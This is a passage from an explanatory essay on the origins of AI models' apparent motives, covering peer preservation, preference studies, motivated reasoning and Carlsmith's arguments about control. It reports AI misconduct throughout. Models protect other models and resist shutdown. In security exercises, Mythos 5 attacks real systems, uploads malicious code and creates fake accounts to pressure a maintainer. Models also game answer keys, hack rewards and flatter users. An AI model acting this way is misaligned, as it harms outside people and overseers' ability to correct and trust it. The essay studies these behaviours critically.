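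Models sometimes protect one another too, which University of California researchers call "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). One suggested explanation is that models learned this from human data, since people protect loved ones and even strangers they empathise with. Copying humans explains the behaviour better than facing the same problem as humans, because saving another program seldom helps an agent with its own task. But the researchers also suggest that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, which could come from post-training.

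### Preferences on paper

It is cheaper to ask models what they prefer than to build a scenario and watch them act. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and looked for a single scale of value that would account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

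Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted a single scale of value better and were less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some models' choices implied disturbing values, such as placing lives in some countries above lives in others, or the model's own welfare above that of some people. The values of larger models were also more alike. This could be because models copy values from their training text, which is much the same across developers, though similar post-training could also contribute.

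Critics object that forcing a model to choose can produce a ranking even where the model has no settled preference. If the wording or order of the options influences its answers, an apparent exchange rate between lives may partly reflect how the questions were asked. Random answers wouldn't fit a single scale, so the consistency still needs explaining. But that consistency is evidence about how models answer questions, which may differ from how they act. When agents resisted in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, their words matched their actions only 43 per cent of the time, and in 35 per cent of cases they promised to take a step and never took it.

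### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that year in which Claude models misbehaved towards real organisations by gaining access to their systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional setting. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

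In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record, with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

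The researchers also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about being well into the task seems to have distorted its judgement.

Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence or escape oversight. Another model, an internal research model, concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet, but stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. It may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most reruns.

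The finding about concealment covers only those four incidents. In a separate exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model was deceiving a real person, even if it hid nothing from its testers.

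In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

Expecting AI to be either power-hungry or naturally kind would not have predicted these incidents well. Persistence at a task is useful to almost any agent with a goal, and training also rewards it directly. The excuses are more recognizably human, since people who badly want a result also find reasons to dismiss whatever stands in the way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) called this failing "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology.

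### Scoring well and pleasing people

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of these excuses and found milder versions. Across five models, in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes, the model recognised a constraint and then argued for a convenient conclusion. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes for Mythos 5, the excuse was that the tests wouldn't check. In one episode, the model concluded that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the answer key probably listed 6.

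Reward-seeking is a disposition to do what will score well even when doing so defeats the purpose of the task. The nearest human counterpart is a student who writes what the examiner wants to read, though the student usually wants the mark for a further reason, such as a job or a parent's approval. A model doesn't need such a reason, because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

The evidence that rewards produced the recklessness is mixed. The mild excuses did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause. However, it suspects that reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score, explains much of why some models tried to leave their test environments more often than others. When tests simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, eight ordinary Claude models never carried it out, but a version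 of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit its rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. This is good evidence that such training can cause wider misconduct, although the training may work partly by changing the assistant's character, as training on insecure code seems to.

Rewards can also improve a model's conduct. Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and rewarded it only for accepting failure. Its median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 6 to 2. The released version, which had less of this training, scored 4.

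Flattery is easier to trace to rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Models learn how to flatter from human writing, but the scoring made them do it so often. A human flatterer generally wants a favour in return and might stop after getting it. A model that has learned to flatter because people reward agreeable answers may keep flattering someone who can do nothing for it.

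### Lessons from apes

In the 1970s, researchers tried to teach sign language to apes and reported remarkable successes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", which some people took for a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had led a project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied film of the lessons and found that many of Nim's signs imitated ones his teachers had just made.

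In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this episode with research on AI scheming. They argue that the ape researchers saw human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for, and that studies of scheming risk the same mistakes. The blackmail story is vulnerable to this criticism because a single transcript can't show why a model acted as it did. DeepMind's shutdown test is less vulnerable because it includes the key control, a shutdown with no work left to interrupt.

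Reading too much into a model's behavior can make the model look better as well as worse. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It had treated their written reasoning like a person's honest testimony, which is also a form of anthropomorphism.

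Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text that only looks as if a mind produced it, as people see faces in clouds. They add that not every psychological description of a machine is mistaken. Researchers can also make the opposite error by rejecting human terms that help predict a machine's behavior. De Waal called this error "anthropodenial" in the study of animals.

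The term "motivated reasoning" led to a useful prediction about Mythos 5. If a wish to finish the task was distorting how the model read the evidence, a copy without the task should read the same evidence more accurately, and the fresh copies did. Somebody who rejected the term because networks feel no temptation might never have thought of the experiment. "Fear of death" was less useful in DeepMind's test, where the threat of being wiped should have mattered if the term applied, but didn't. A human term can be useful for one model in one setting and still fail elsewhere, so each use needs its own test.

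### Recognisable goals and safe ones

In November 2025, Carlsmith argued that when AIs had misbehaved, they had mostly been pursuing goals that people can recognise. Some were trying to be helpful or harmless, some were trying to finish a task, and some were acting out a familiar character. Others may have come to value survival or power for its own sake. He knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, but warned that this could change fast.

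The results from 2026 mostly support him. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and the agents in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios usually cited themselves, their work or other people as their reasons. But this test is easy to pass, because researchers build scenarios around shutdown, secrets and rivals, which give a model little chance to reveal an interest that nobody has thought of. Models also explain themselves in language that people developed to describe human reasons. A goal that is easy to name can still be odd in detail, such as wanting to match an answer key that the model thinks is wrong.

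Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. He finds certain models' private reasoning creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look strange if we fully understood them. He also thinks that anyone who treats a chatbot's bizarre outburst as a sign that AI is hard to control should treat the absence of more outbursts as a sign that it is easier to control.

Carlsmith also argues that the instruction-following machines he favours can be safe without human-like motives, and he compares them to image classifiers. If someone alters a picture in the right way, a classifier can make mistakes that no person would, yet it can still be reliable enough for everyday use. The comparison is limited because an agent with a difficult goal searches for options, including any that its scruples don't cover, whereas a classifier doesn't search for pictures it will misclassify. Carlsmith acknowledges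 this problem.

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term aim than one with perfect values. They expect attempts to build one to fail, because control would help with almost any goal, so a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would always have a reason to get around its restraints. Carlsmith also expects them to say that AIs' good behaviour in new situations today is the wrong sort of evidence, because no AI has yet had a real opportunity to take over, and that is when refusal matters most.

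The break-ins give some support to both sides. Mythos 5 could state that attacks would harm real people, but when a task was hard it found reasons to set that objection aside, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would fear. However, in a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for its successors, and Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix these particular faults. Even though the test was designed to provoke failure, a rate of 30 per cent would still be far too high in a machine able to seize control. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

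The break-ins also suggest that having a recognisable motive doesn't make a machine safe. Wanting to finish a job is one of the most ordinary human motives, and it was enough to lead these models to attack strangers.

The table lists the most likely reasons for the motives researchers have observed. None of the experiments clearly supports shared selection pressure as a reason, although flattery may have spread partly because companies kept the versions of their models that users liked.

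| Observed motive | Nearest human counterpart | Likeliest ground |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a task despite a shutdown notice | Writing on after the bell in an exam | Shared problem, strengthened by rewards for finished work |
| Avoiding deletion or replacement | Fear of death, or of losing a job | Copying and shared problem, which tests have not yet separated |
| Keeping access and computing power | Guarding a budget or a set of tools | Shared problem |
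| Protecting other models | Loyalty or sympathy | Copying, perhaps with training against causing harm |
| Protecting people who depend on its work | Conscientiousness | Copying and training to be helpful |
| Consistent stated preferences | Opinions in a survey | Mostly copying, if the preferences are stable |
| Scoring well at the expense of the task's purpose | Writing what the examiner wants to read | Training reward |
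| Flattery | Ingratiation | Training reward, using skills copied from people |
| Dismissing evidence that would stop the task | Motivated reasoning | Uncertain, with training reward and copying both plausible |
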